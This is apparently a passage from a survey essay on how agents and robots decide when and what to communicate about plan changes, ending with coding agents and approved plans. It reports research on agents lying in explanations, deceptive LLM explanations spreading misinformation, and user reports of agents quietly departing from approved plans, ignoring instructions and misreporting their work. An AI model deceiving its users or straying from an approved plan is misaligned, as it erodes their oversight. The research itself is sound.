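The team that followed the rule completed every mission. It sent fewer messages when each one carried a greater penalty, and it began announcing its waypoints when visibility was poor. The cautious team also completed every mission, but sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. The reckless team failed even under normal conditions, because nobody sent a moderately important message and the company got stuck on the way.

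In a second mission, the reckless team escorted transport helicopters and succeeded with only one or two messages. When Tambe made the transports arrive late at the meeting point, the team failed. A designer who tested such a team only on missions that went to plan would therefore think it efficient and miss the problem.

Every member of these teams was software, so the cautious team's messages couldn't annoy anyone. They did use computing time and, in a real battle, might have given away the team's position.

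### Talking to someone in a kitchen

Later planners apply the same reasoning to longer tasks and to people. *ConTaCT* (Unhelkar and Shah, 2016) is intended for disaster response and search-and-rescue teams. Its agents start without a map of their surroundings and decide for themselves whether each discovery is worth sharing. In simulations, they performed about as well as agents using other communication policies while communicating substantially less.

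In *Decision-Making for Bidirectional Communication in Sequential Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, Unhelkar, Li and Shah tested a planner called CommPlan with a real robot arm. A person made four sandwiches while the robot poured four cups of juice, and the two couldn't use the same work station at once. The robot could say where it was going, ask where the person was going, or ask the person to make the next sandwich at a particular station.

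CommPlan includes a cost for interrupting, which is highest just after the robot has spoken:

cost = ρ_a × ρ_b^(1 − *t*/*h*)

Here *t* is the time since the last message and *h* is the length of the interruption interval, which was three seconds. With ρ_a at 1 and ρ_b at 15, the penalty for a second message is 15 immediately after the first, 3.9 after a second and a half, and 1 from three seconds onward. The robot also loses points if it announces where it is going and doesn't go there, so each announcement increases the penalty for a later change of plan.

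Every 0.3 seconds, the planner compared possible movements and messages by their likely effect on the rest of the task. It used a model of human behaviour learned from three people working without messages. The researchers set the effects of messages by hand, assuming, for example, that people would answer 90 per cent of the robot's questions.

Fifteen people worked with CommPlan, with a silent robot, and with a robot that followed hand-written rules. Under those rules, the robot announced each new activity and asked a question when it was unsure where the person was going. It could also suggest a station if it expected that it and the person would get in each other's way. It never spoke during the interruption interval. The score in the table combines speed with a penalty for collisions, and scores closer to zero are better.

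| Robot | Average score | Time taken | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | −292 | 95.4 seconds | 0 |
| Hand-written rules | −312 | 98.7 seconds | 4.4 |
| CommPlan | −236 | 88.4 seconds | 5.4 |

CommPlan scored significantly better than the other two. On average, the robot that followed the hand-written rules did slightly worse than the silent one, even though the rules seemed sensible. CommPlan sent only one more message than the rule-following robot, so its advantage came mostly from what it said and when. For instance, it might begin by asking the person to work at a station where the robot wouldn't be in the way, then say nothing while the person worked there.

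This result is tentative. Only CommPlan planned its movements and messages together, so some of its advantage may have come from better movements. The differences in time were not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in people's ratings of the three robots. CommPlan also occasionally repeated itself. The robot was announcing the next step of a shared task, not a departure from a plan the person already knew.

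Another weakness is assuming that everyone will respond the same way, since some people will follow a suggestion and others won't. The planner in *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) instead estimates how willing a person is to adapt to the robot, and updates that estimate as they work. Robots need to limit their questions as well as their announcements. *Knowing When to Ask* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that works out which uncertainties could change its plan and asks only about those.

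### Salt in the sugar dispenser

To decide whether an announcement is worth making, an agent has to estimate what the person doesn't know. Bolander and Grosinger's *Epistemic Proactivity via Reasoning about Beliefs and Expectations using Plausibility Models* shows how a robot could use logic to make this estimate. In their example, Hanna is about to have coffee and thinks a dispenser contains sugar, but Rob, a robot, knows it contains salt. Hanna also wrongly thinks the blue car behind her house is red. Rob should probably mention the salt, but there may never be a reason to mention the car.

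Rob's model contains a set of possible worlds, ranked by how plausible Hanna finds them. It also records which worlds she can't tell apart in advance, and which she still won't be able to tell apart once she has acted. Hanna expects something if it is true in the most plausible of the worlds that she can't tell apart in advance. What she will believe afterwards depends only on the worlds that she still can't tell apart then. After a sip of salty coffee, she will know that the dispenser contains salt, although she had expected sugar. Written with *E* for "Hanna expects", a false expectation of φ is

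¬φ ∧ *E*φ

In words, φ is false but Hanna expects it.

Rob also needs a description of what Hanna would want to avoid, *U*, which here is disgust, and a sequence of actions she is likely to take, such as pouring and sipping. An announcement is then relevant if it meets three conditions:

- *U* is not true now;
- after the actions, *U* will be true although Hanna expects it to be false;
- if Rob makes the announcement first, Hanna will no longer have this false expectation.

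"The dispenser contains salt" meets all three. "The car is blue" fails the third, because Hanna would still expect to enjoy her coffee. The third condition also excludes vague messages. If a crew is driving to meet the drone at Fire A, "changing course" might leave them expecting it to arrive by another route, whereas "going to Fire B first" would not.

This method lets the robot speak without waiting for a question, which matters because someone who is confident in a false expectation has no reason to ask. Hanna, for example, wouldn't think to ask what was in the sugar dispenser. The method also doesn't need a joint goal, so it covers a person who is only watching.

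Bolander and Grosinger prove that a computer can find a relevant announcement efficiently if the outcome to avoid is a fact about the world, not about someone's beliefs. However, the model it has to search can itself become very large as the number of actions grows. The logic also assumes that Hanna trusts what Rob tells her, and it has no measure of how bad an outcome is or how annoying a message would be. Tambe's rule includes both measures, but requires some other way to find out what the person believes.

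### Too early or too late

A true and relevant message can still come too late. If Rob speaks before Hanna pours, she keeps her coffee. If he speaks after she pours but before she sips, the coffee is spoiled, but she doesn't have to taste it. If he speaks after she sips, the message is useless.

The drone's crew has a similar deadline. If the drone reports the change before they leave, they lose no time. After that, each minute of delay wastes two minutes, because they also have to drive back, so a report four minutes into the drive wastes eight.

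Speaking as early as possible may interrupt Hanna needlessly, because Rob can't be sure what she will do next. If she is only on her way to the toilet, she won't care about the dispenser. If she is on the phone, the salt can probably wait until she hangs up, but a reminder to take insulin may be worth interrupting her for. Bolander and Grosinger give the real example of hospital robots called TUGs, which annoy people with relentless announcements. They suggest that a robot could compare how much each possible delay in speaking would add to the person's revised plan. If Hanna usually takes sugar at this time of day, Rob should speak before she pours.

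A message sent before the action also leaves time for a reply. The system in *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) lets people receiving physical assistance use ordinary language to change a robot's planned position, speed or force in real time.

An agent that fails to foresee a person's surprise may still notice it. In *When to explain*, Krause and Vossen (2020) argue that agents that explain themselves only when asked will miss many people who need an explanation. They suggest looking for signs of confusion such as lowered eyebrows, tightened eyelids, a rising tone of voice, or an "um", which signals more uncertainty than an "uh". Other prompts for an explanation include an urgent danger that the person has overlooked, the agent's own uncertainty, and a disagreement about how to reach the goal. Krause and Vossen hadn't yet built this classification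 into an agent. It would also be hard to apply to the drone, which can't see its supervisor's face.

People may welcome a robot that talks with them but dislike one that talks too often. *Effect of Adaptive Communication Support on LLM-powered Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) reports that earlier studies found people considered robots more intelligent and collaborative when communication went both ways. But it says the effects of different forms and frequencies of such communication on performance and people's preferences had not been explored.

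### What to mention first

An agent that has changed its whole plan may have a dozen new steps to report, and a busy person may stop listening after two. In *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, Persiani and Hellström show that reporting the steps in the order the agent will carry them out can be a poor choice.

The robot picks the message that would most increase the probability the user assigns to its real plan, so it favours mentioning steps that appear in few of the other plans the user considers possible.

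Suppose the supervisor considers four plans equally likely. The drone first refills at the lake in all four. It then goes to Fire B in two of them, and only one of those two ends with picking up a stranded group. If the drone is following that one, saying "I will refill at the lake" leaves the plan's probability at 25 per cent, and "I will go to Fire B" raises it to 50. "I will pick up the stranded group" raises it to 100, so the last step is the best one to mention first.

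Persiani and Hellström tested this with 10 people, who imagined meeting a robot in a warehouse and asking what it was doing. In each of 12 scenarios, the robot was going to collect two objects and leave by one of three doors. Participants read the robot's planned steps one at a time and guessed its goal from three options, or said they didn't know. In plan order, a typical description began with the robot going to the central corridor. In the informative order, the description of the same plan began with the robot picking up a red circle.

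With the informative order, 85 per cent of guesses were correct after people read a fifth of the plan, or about two steps. To do as well, they needed half the plan when the robot listed its steps backwards, and almost all of it when the robot listed them in plan order. Backward order worked fairly well because the last steps usually reveal the goal.

The study measured only how quickly people identified the robot's goal, and the participants had no other task. Someone standing in the corridor may care more about which way the robot will move next than about which door it will eventually use. The method also assumes that the robot knows which plans the user has in mind. When its plan changes, the robot would have to assume that the user still considers the old plan very likely, and mention whatever rules that plan out.

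### Choosing a channel

CommPlan's robot spoke, but Unhelkar and colleagues designed the planner around types of message, so a robot using it could also announce its intentions with text or visual signals. The channel changes how much a message interrupts the person and how likely they are to notice and understand it, so it affects whether the message is worth sending.

Speech can reach someone who is looking elsewhere and can name a new destination, but it competes with other conversations. A light on the robot interrupts less, but it can convey only a few meanings, which people have to learn, and someone facing the other way won't see it. A robot with a head can look toward the object it is about to pick up. People don't have to learn this signal if they read the robot's gaze as they would a person's, but gaze can't easily point out something in another room. A path projected on the floor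 shows a robot's route more exactly than a sentence could. An augmented-reality headset can show the same path without marking the floor, but only to its wearer. A display on the outside of a vehicle can reach several pedestrians at once if they are close enough to read it.

A designer could account for these differences by multiplying the benefit of a message by the probability that the person notices and understands it. Suppose that a light takes one second of the supervisor's attention and gets through 30 per cent of the time, while speech takes ten seconds and gets through 95 per cent of the time. If silence would waste an average of 480 seconds, speech saves a net 446 seconds and the light saves 143. If silence would waste only 10 seconds, the light saves 2 seconds and speech takes more time than it saves. With these numbers, the drone should use the light when the expected loss from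 silence is between about 3 and 14 seconds, and speak when the loss is greater.

CommPlan avoids the problem of misunderstanding by giving the robot a small, fixed vocabulary and assuming that people will interpret it correctly. That assumption is safer for "I am going to pour juice at station two" than for a flashing amber light. If the supervisor took the light to mean that the drone was faulty, they could step in, which the signal was meant to prevent.

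## What an explanation of a change should say

A flashing light can show the supervisor that the drone has changed its plan, but not why. A spoken message can include a reason, but seldom more than one or two, so the agent has to choose what to mention. The right choice depends on what the person already knows and which question the change has raised.

### Why this, why now and why replan?

In *Explainable Planning* (2017), Fox, Long and Magazzeni list six questions people ask about a planner's decisions. The simplest, "Why did you do that?", often means "Why did you do that rather than what I would have done?" Fox and colleagues warn against answers such as "because it got me closer to the goal", which would fit almost any action.

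A better answer compares the plan with the one the person had in mind. According to *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions* (2018), a planner's choice is justified if it turns out at least as well as the user's alternative. The software can test this by simulating the plan up to the disputed point, inserting the person's preferred action, and planning again from there. Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026), in *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, place questions about such alternatives on the highest rung of a "ladder" of causal reasoning, because the robot has to imagine events that never happened.

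In one of Fox and colleagues' examples, two planetary rovers share a mission that takes 53 time units. A user asks why the first rover collected a rock sample when the second could have done it. If the first rover isn't allowed to collect the sample, the best new plan takes 63 units. This shows that the original choice was better but doesn't explain why. The reason is that the first rover can't reach the soil site and doesn't carry the right camera, so collecting the rock sample is the only useful job it can do.

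The comparison also needs a measure that both sides accept. A drone that minimises the area burned can show that its new route is better by that measure, but that doesn't address its supervisor's worry about a crew waiting at Fire A.

"Why do you need to replan?" is a different question, and the answer is usually that a fact the old plan depended on has changed. Fox and colleagues describe software that lists these facts for the whole plan and monitors them for changes. An underwater vehicle using it was 215 seconds into an inspection when it detected that it could no longer travel between two points further along its route, a trip the plan required at 401 seconds. The software could therefore identify both the changed fact and the action that would fail, about three minutes ahead. This also answers "Why now?", because the vehicle had only just detected the change.

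This method explains changes an agent is forced to make. It would not explain the drone's turn toward Fire B, because the plan to reach Fire A would still have worked. In that case, the answer to "Why now?" is that the drone has just detected a better use of its time.

People may also ask why an agent is not replanning. For example, if a current slows the underwater vehicle so that each leg takes longer than expected, an operator may want to know why the plan is still good.

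### A new target or a new order

Gervasio and colleagues advised that naming a new target may be enough to explain a change of plan, but that a reordering of known targets also needs a reason.

Suppose the supervisor knows about both fires and thinks each burns one hectare a minute. The drone can reach Fire A in 8 minutes or Fire B in 10, and the fires are 12 minutes apart. If it goes to Fire A first, the fires burn 8 + 20 = 28 hectares before it reaches them. If it goes to Fire B first, they burn 10 + 22 = 32. The supervisor therefore expects it to start with Fire A.

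In fact, Fire B is burning three hectares a minute. The total burned is 68 hectares if the drone goes to Fire A first and 52 if it goes to Fire B first, so the drone turns. The explanation "Going to Fire B first" would not change the supervisor's figures, so the turn would still look like a mistake. "Fire B is growing three times as fast as Fire A" would make the turn look right. "Fire B is growing faster" might not be enough, because going to Fire B first is better only if it burns more than 1.4 times as fast as Fire A.

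A supervisor who had never heard of Fire B, by contrast, needs to be told that it exists. They can then probably guess that it is more urgent, since the drone wouldn't leave Fire A otherwise. If the new target were a stranded group, the greater urgency would be obvious.

Myers and Gervasio describe such a system in a 2018 patent application. It picks out actions that a user may not expect and shows a context and a rationale for them.

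### The smallest correction that works

Model reconciliation turns this reasoning into a general method. It first appeared in 2017, in an earlier paper also called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. The example there is Fetch, a one-armed mobile robot that may topple over unless it tucks in its arm and crouches before driving. Someone who doesn't know this expects it to pick up a block, drive and put the block down, and sees no point in tucking the arm. Telling them "driving requires a tucked arm" is enough for the plan to make sense to them, even though they still don't know that the robot also has to crouch.

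If M is again the person's model and π is the robot's plan, a set of corrections E is a complete explanation when

cost of π in M + E = lowest cost of any plan in M + E

The robot looks for the complete explanation with the fewest corrections:

1. It writes both models as lists of facts, covering the starting situation, the goals, and what each action requires, changes and costs.
2. It finds the facts on which the two lists differ.
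3. It corrects one of these facts in the person's model and works out the best plan in the corrected version.
4. If its own plan is now as good as the best one, it stops. If not, it tries the other single corrections, then pairs, and so on.

The robot tries smaller sets of differences before larger ones, so the first set that works is the shortest complete explanation. But the robot has to solve a planning problem to test each set, and ten differences allow up to 1,024 sets.

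It would be quicker for the robot to reveal every difference, but that would bury the useful facts. It would also be quicker to mention only the differences that concern actions in its own plan, but that would not explain what is wrong with the plan the person expected. Even the shortest complete explanation can stop working when the person learns another true fact. A longer kind of explanation prevents this by including enough facts that no further correction can overturn it.

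The method assumes that the robot knows the person's model, and that the person can find the best plan as well as the robot can.

### The blocked corridor

Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues (2019), in *Expectation-Aware Planning*, apply this to a robot searching a damaged building while a commander outside follows it on an old map. The two important passages are a near corridor, close to the robot's starting point, and a far corridor, close to its goal. The commander thinks the near corridor is blocked and the far one is clear. The robot knows the reverse is true, so it sets off through the near corridor.

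| What the robot tells the commander | How its route looks to the commander |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Impossible |
| The near corridor is clear | Possible, but worse than the route through the far corridor |
| The far corridor is blocked | Still impossible |
| Both facts | The best available |

The shortest complete explanation contains both facts, because neither is enough alone. The commander is also wrong about a door, which the map shows as locked although it is open to the robot. The explanation leaves out the door because it doesn't change which route is best.

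The later *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* tested whether people explain plans this way by having 22 students take the robot's place. Each student explained 12 routes by marking corrections on a teammate's outdated map. Twelve of the students only had to show that each route was correct and the best available, and they mostly marked every difference between their map and the teammate's. The other 10 also had to use as little information as possible, and they mostly gave the shortest complete explanation. Many in the first group added written comments, and participants were less sure that map corrections were sufficient than that they were necessary.

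In a second study, 27 people played the commander and had to decide whether a route they were shown was the best one or merely workable. A correct answer earned 50 points, a wrong one lost 20, and asking for an explanation took away 5. People who asked for explanations usually answered correctly. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because whenever the explanation was complete, the right answer was that the route was the best, so someone who just trusted the robot would have done as well. But on a few maps, some people received an explanation that proved only that the route was workable, and most of them also answered correctly.

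### Explaining a good plan or following an easier one

An agent that could explain its best plan may do better with a slightly worse plan that needs less explanation. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations for Human-Aware Planning*, choose the plan with the lowest score, where

score = number of corrections + α × extra cost of the plan

The extra cost is measured against the robot's best plan. In the parcel example, the lobby plan is the best and needs one correction, about the boxes, so it scores 1. The door plan needs no correction but takes three minutes longer, so it scores 3α. The robot therefore explains itself and goes through the lobby if α is above one third. (In Zhang and colleagues' planner, a high α had the opposite effect.)

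The second human study included plans of both kinds and some in between.

| Plan | Average number of corrections | Average cost to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's best | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| In between | 1 | 8.5 |
| The best according to the person's map | 0 | 16 |

These averages come from different numbers of cases on different maps, so they illustrate the trade-off without measuring it precisely. People asked for explanations less often when the plan was the best one on their own map, but they still asked about a third of the time. They did not ask in 20 to 25 per cent of cases where the plan should have looked wrong to them. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute both results partly to the difficulty of working out the best route by eye. The comparison between plan types is also weak because it uses only 13 responses to plans of the last kind and 12 to those in between.

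Searching through possible models of the person takes time. An approximate version of the method took 19 seconds on one problem when the models differed in two ways, and 93 minutes when they differed in ten.

Expectation-aware planning avoids this search by treating each explanation as an action in the plan, with its own cost. The planner tracks both the real situation and what the person believes, and takes an action only if it is possible in both. Sreedharan and colleagues' planner solved 39 of 75 test problems within the time limit, while the older method solved 22. It did slightly worse than the older method on one of the five kinds of problem.

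In the damaged building, most actions cost 10. The robot's best route costs 80 and needs two messages, while a route through the supposedly locked door costs about 100 and needs one. The robot takes its best route and explains both corridors if a message costs 1, but if a message costs 100, it goes through the door and mentions only the blocked far corridor. The choice changes when a message costs about 20.

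The robot doesn't have to tell the commander that the door is unlocked, because opening it shows this. Similarly, some participants in the first human study pointed out that an observer who has watched a robot pass through a corridor doesn't need to hear that the corridor is clear. An agent that explains itself after acting can therefore sometimes say less, though by then the person may already have intervened.

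### What people wanted from a kitchen robot

Wang and colleagues asked people what an explanation should contain. Their 33 participants, all from academic institutions, read short accounts of a robot doing something unexpected in a kitchen. In one, a user asks the robot to put used cups in the dishwasher. The cups are on a nearby table, but the robot goes to the dishwasher first. Each participant responded to at least three of the six scenarios.

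For each scenario, participants rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation. Across 120 responses, each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.30 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.93 to 5.62). If half the people at one level of surprise wanted an explanation, about 77 per cent would want one at the next level up.

They then rated the usefulness of six kinds of explanation. The table adds what each might sound like if it came from the drone.

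| What the explanation contained | Drone version | Average usefulness, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The action | "I am turning left" | 1.53 |
| The overall goal | "I am fighting the fires" | 1.59 |
| The key contextual factor | "Fire B is growing three times as fast as Fire A" | 4.38 |
| The key factor and a redundant action | The same, and "I will then drop water" | 4.06 |
| Many current beliefs | Fire sizes, wind, fuel and water level | 3.88 |
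| Many current intentions | Every remaining step of the mission | 3.34 |

The overall goal scored low, but participants had already read what the robot's task was, so they learned nothing new from it. Naming a new target can still be enough, because for a supervisor who hasn't heard of Fire B, its existence is the key contextual factor.

Wang and colleagues report no statistical test of the differences between these averages. The gap between 4.38 and 1.53 is too wide to be chance, but the one between 4.38 and 4.06 could be. They also analysed the 120 responses as if each came from a different person, so the confidence interval for the effect of surprise is probably too narrow.

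The scenarios also limit the results. The researchers chose every action because it was likely to be unexpected, so the study doesn't show how often people want explanations of a robot's ordinary behaviour. Participants read about a robot, with no other task and nothing at stake. They rated how useful an explanation seemed, but the researchers did not check whether it helped participants understand or predict the robot.

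### Expected successors

Wang and colleagues turned these findings into two procedures for BDI agents. The first determines when the robot explains an action. For each action *a*, the robot stores a set N(*a*) of the actions that the user expects to follow *a*. If the next action isn't in the set, the robot explains it and adds it to the set. A robot that starts with empty sets explains every new pair of consecutive actions once. A designer can reduce the number of explanations by adding obvious pairs in advance, such as opening a door and going through it, and can keep separate sets for each user.

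The method is simple enough to run on almost any robot, but it mostly ignores context. Once the drone had explained a switch from Fire A to Fire B, it would treat the same switch as expected on every later mission, even if the reason was different.

The second procedure selects the content of the explanation. It collects the conditions that led the robot to adopt its current intention, along with those behind any larger intention that the current one serves. It then finds the next action that will change one of these conditions. In the kitchen, the explanation is that the dishwasher is closed (the condition) and the robot is going there to open it (the action). Wang and colleagues built a prototype in a simulated household but did not test its explanations on people.

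### Finding where two accounts differ

These methods need some estimate of what the person believes. *Finding Uncommon Ground* (Spillner, Zargham and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that has put a birthday cake out on the patio. If its owner asks why, "It has to stay cool" is true but useless, because the owner already knows that. The owner probably wants to know why the cake isn't in the fridge.

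The owner may not realise that the cake is too big for the fridge, or that it is colder outside than inside. Or they may know both but think a cake shouldn't be left on a patio, and will want to correct the robot. Spillner and colleagues propose that the robot keep a memory of its interactions with each user and mention whichever fact that user is least likely to know.

The robot could also find out by talking. In *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue*, Dennis and Oren (2021) describe a dialogue between two participants who each have a record of what they think happened. One asks why an action did or did not take place. The answer names the plan behind it, the next answer names the beliefs that triggered the plan, and so on back to what the robot perceived. At each step, the participants either agree or find a disagreement to pursue.

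In one example, a planetary rover stops at a waypoint instead of driving on to its destination. Both sides agree that it was at the waypoint and still intended to continue. They disagree about whether the ground ahead was safe, and the rover reports when it perceived that the ground had become unsafe. In another example, a robot at a storage site inspects some barrels when the other participant expected it to inspect a wall. Both participants knew that both inspections were due, but they had ranked them differently. The drone's reordering of two known fires could cause the same kind of disagreement.

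Dennis and Oren prove that the conversation always ends, and that participants who disagree about an action can use it to trace the disagreement to a difference in perceptions, plans or priorities. They may find only one difference at a time, and finding one doesn't settle who is right, since the rover's sensor could be faulty. In Dennis and Oren's tests, both participants were programs, and the method assumes that neither participant forgets a fact or makes a mistake in reasoning, though people often do.

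### Explaining a failure

If the drone turned because its steering had failed, the supervisor would need to know the cause in order to help. LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive or Proactive?*, showed 186 people videos of a robot that was supposed to put a screw into a tray called a caddy. Each person saw three failures, each with a different kind of explanation:

- The basic version said only that the robot could not complete its task.
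- The reactive version named the action that had failed, as in "I could not pick screw because I was not able to detect screw".
- The proactive version named the cause as soon as the robot noticed it, and said what it would therefore be unable to do.

Participants then chose the cause of the failure from a list. The table shows how many chose correctly.

| What had gone wrong | Basic | Failed action | Cause |
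|---|---|---|---|
| The screw bin was empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Someone had moved the bin | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| The caddy was out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

Explanations that named the cause worked best each time. They also came earlier, which could have affected how people rated the robot but is less likely to explain why they understood the failure better.

The reactive version shows that an explanation can raise trust and still mislead people. Across the three failures, it raised trust from 3.66 to 4.08 out of 7 compared with the basic version, and people were more confident that they knew what had happened. But when the bin was empty, 52 per cent of the people who heard it thought that the robot had failed to see screws that were there, compared with 5 per cent after the basic version. People who made this mistake would probably have checked the camera when they needed to refill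 the bin. The robot's statement was true, since it had not detected a screw, but it didn't mention that the bin was empty.

### Explanations that satisfy without being true

A false explanation can also restore confidence. In model reconciliation, an explanation counts as complete if the plan looks best after the corrections, whether or not the corrections are true. If boxes are blocking the door, the parcel robot could tell the manager that, or it could say the door is locked, and either statement would make the lobby route look best. But a manager who believed the door was locked would needlessly go looking for a key.

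The original method rules this out by allowing only corrections that agree with the robot's own model. In *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019) examine what happens when designers give agents more freedom. They argue that an agent able to model a person's beliefs can also manipulate those beliefs, and might do so for the good of the team. A designer could build this behaviour in deliberately, so it need not come from a mistake in the agent's goals. They use a thought experiment about teamwork to explore how people view such behaviour, and compare the moral problem to a doctor's decision about what to tell a patient.

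False explanations can be very persuasive. MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) summarises a randomised controlled trial in which deceptive explanations from language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. The trial did not test agents explaining their own actions, where a person may have other evidence, but a supervisor watching a symbol on a map has very little other evidence.

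An honest explanation can still be false, because the agent's own model may be wrong. If the drone's heat sensor registers a sunlit rock as a fire, the drone may be sincere but wrong when it reports that "Fire B is growing three times as fast." A designer can make such errors easier to catch by having the drone send something the supervisor can check, such as a camera image of Fire B.

The designer can also check whether the stated reason was the real one by changing that fact and running the planner again. In the earlier calculation, a drone that believed both fires were growing at the same rate should have gone to Fire A first. If its planner still chose Fire B, the difference in growth was not the real reason. This check suits planners that always give the same answer to the same problem, which Fox and colleagues say most do. It is harder to apply to language-model agents, which can vary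 between runs and sometimes misreport what they have done.

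## Language-model agents that depart from a stated plan

The supervisor had to work out the drone's plan from its flight, but people who use language-model agents can often read the plan before any work begins. In these agents, a language model chooses an action, such as opening a file, running a command or clicking a link, then receives the result as text and chooses the next action. Many of these agents write software, and several developers have added a stage where the agent proposes a plan and the user approves it.

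Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a booking website that shows the wrong date to customers abroad. The agent says it plans to find the code that formats dates, write a test that reproduces the bug, change the code, and run tests to check the change. The user approves the plan.

### What approval changes

Once a user has approved an agent's plan, they no longer have to infer its course from its first few actions. Approval also gives the user a normative expectation, and people demand a justification when someone breaks that kind of expectation. The agent's observer model, which represents what the user expects, is also easier to build because the software has a copy of the approved plan.

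However, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, describe such written plans as advisory, with nothing to enforce them. A BDI agent stores its intentions separately and has a rule for dropping them. A language-model agent usually has only the words of the plan, within the text that the model receives at each step. As the agent adds file contents, error messages and its own earlier reasoning to that text, the plan may influence the model's next action less.

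The four-step plan also leaves open which files the agent may change, how thorough the tests should be, and what the agent should do if the bug is in the database. If the agent edits a second file, the user may think it has departed from the plan when it was only filling in a detail. A longer plan would settle more of these questions but would take the user longer to read.

### How coding agents ask for approval

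Anthropic's *Permission modes*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, describes a plan mode in which the agent explores by reading files and running commands, then writes a plan. The software normally blocks edits to the source code until the user approves the plan. The user can ask for changes or rewrite the plan in a text editor.

When users approve a plan, they also choose whether to review every edit or let the agent continue in auto mode, where a second model checks actions before they run. This model blocks actions that go beyond the user's request, target unfamiliar infrastructure, or seem to result from hostile text the agent has read. An agent could skip the test that reproduces the date bug without being blocked on any of these grounds.

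Other developers' agents work similarly. JetBrains' coding agent, Junie, pauses after proposing a plan, and the user can confirm it, revise it or save it for later. JetBrains points out that adjusting a plan is much faster than undoing unwanted code. According to xAI's *Plan Mode*, the company's agent can also start planning unprompted when a task looks ambiguous.

In plan mode, OpenAI's agent Codex is instructed not to change files but can still do so, according to Vaughan's (2026) independent guide, *Planning Mode in Practice*. Vaughan finds that the model almost always obeys, but still recommends working on a disposable branch of the code when the stakes are high. OpenAI's *Codex* documentation describes two firmer controls, a sandbox that limits what the agent can reach and a policy for when it must stop and ask. Both limit the damage an agent can do, but they don't check whether it is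 following the plan.

OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* (2025) treats the plan for a long job as a "living document" that the agent revises as it works. An agent that changes course must record the reason in a decision log, and the plan also has sections for progress and surprises. The agent must go on to the next milestone without asking the user. OpenAI reports that a very similar file has enabled Codex to work for more than seven hours from a single prompt.

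A user who returns after seven hours can therefore find out why the plan changed, but too late to object. The log is also supposed to contain every decision, so the user has to tell the significant deviations from the routine ones.

### What users complain about

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Kim and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft and Georgia Tech looked for cases where agents had carried out delegated work in ways their users did not expect. They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, dating from January 2025 to June 2026, and left out complaints that an agent simply wasn't good enough at a task. Using a language model to label the posts, they found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts and sorted them into 23 categories, six of which appear here.

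| What the agent did | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|
| Kept running without making progress | 15.4% |
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departed from the expected or agreed course | 11.5% |
| Misreported what it had done | 10.3% |
| Took on work outside the task | 7.5% |
| Kept to a plan that events had invalidated | 0.5% |

The 11.5 per cent includes departures from plans that users had accepted. The researchers paraphrase one user's complaint as "I approve the plan, then it quietly does something else." The figure also includes failures to take steps that users expected but had not agreed with the agent, such as testing a fix before applying it, so not every case is a broken agreement.

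Users reported about 22 departures from a plan for every case of an agent sticking to an outdated one. Agents may depart from their plans that much more often, or users may underreport the cases where agents stick to outdated ones. An agent that follows an outdated plan is doing what the user approved, so the user may blame the plan or not notice the problem.

Mittal and colleagues class ignored instructions, departures, poor plans and failures to adapt as adherence failures. These fell from 31.4 to 20.7 per cent of all reported failures over the 18 months. The fall is encouraging but doesn't show that agents strayed less often. If there were 31 adherence failures among 100 reports at the start and 31 among 150 at the end, their share would fall by about as much with no change in their number. Reports of agents running too long or wasting resources did make up a growing share. Mittal and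 colleagues suggest that models became better at following instructions, and that users responded by giving them larger tasks.

Reddit posts are a poor measure of how often something happens because people post about experiences that annoyed or surprised them. The largest of the eight communities were about coding, and two communities supplied more than half of the posts. Most of the failures the labelling model flagged were real, but it missed about a third of the failures in a test sample.

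The researchers therefore also surveyed 73 experienced users, who each read short scenarios and rated five categories. A failure's frequency on Reddit was almost unrelated to how many participants had experienced it (rank correlation 0.03), so the 11.5 per cent does not measure how likely an agent is to depart from its plan.

In the survey, the kinds of failure that participants rated as more severe also tended to be the ones they thought were harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61 across the 23 categories. Nobody tested whether participants would actually miss these failures, and only 14 to 17 people rated each category. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less severe, and generally as easier to notice, than people who were imagining it, which could account for some of the correlation. Nearly half of the participants worked in software engineering, and all used agents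 often, so a beginner might notice less.

### Scoring a run against its plan

Researchers who have the full record of an agent's actions can compare it with the plan directly. Liu and colleagues did this for the four phases in the booking example, which are navigation (finding the relevant code), reproduction, patching and validation. Their software labels each action with a phase and then calculates three ratios:

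- Phase compliance is the share of the plan's phases that appear in the run.
- Order compliance is the largest number of phases that first appear in the planned order, divided by the number of phases in the plan.
- Phase fidelity is the number of phases in the plan, divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the run together. It falls when the agent does other kinds of work.

The plan compliance score is the geometric mean of the three:

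score = (phase compliance × order compliance × phase fidelity)^(1/3)

An agent that finds the code, changes it and stops has carried out two of the four phases, both in order, so the first two ratios are each 0.5. It does nothing outside the plan, so the third ratio is 1. The score is the cube root of 0.25, or 0.63. The table compares this run with several others.

| Run | Phase compliance | Order compliance | Phase fidelity | Score |
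|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four phases in order | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All four, then the project's existing tests | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.93 |
| Reproduction before navigation | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.91 |
| No validation | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Navigation and patching only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.63 |

A missing phase lowers two of the ratios, so it reduces the score more than a swap does. Running the existing tests also reduces the score, although it is good practice, because the plan mentioned only new tests and the score measures agreement with the plan.

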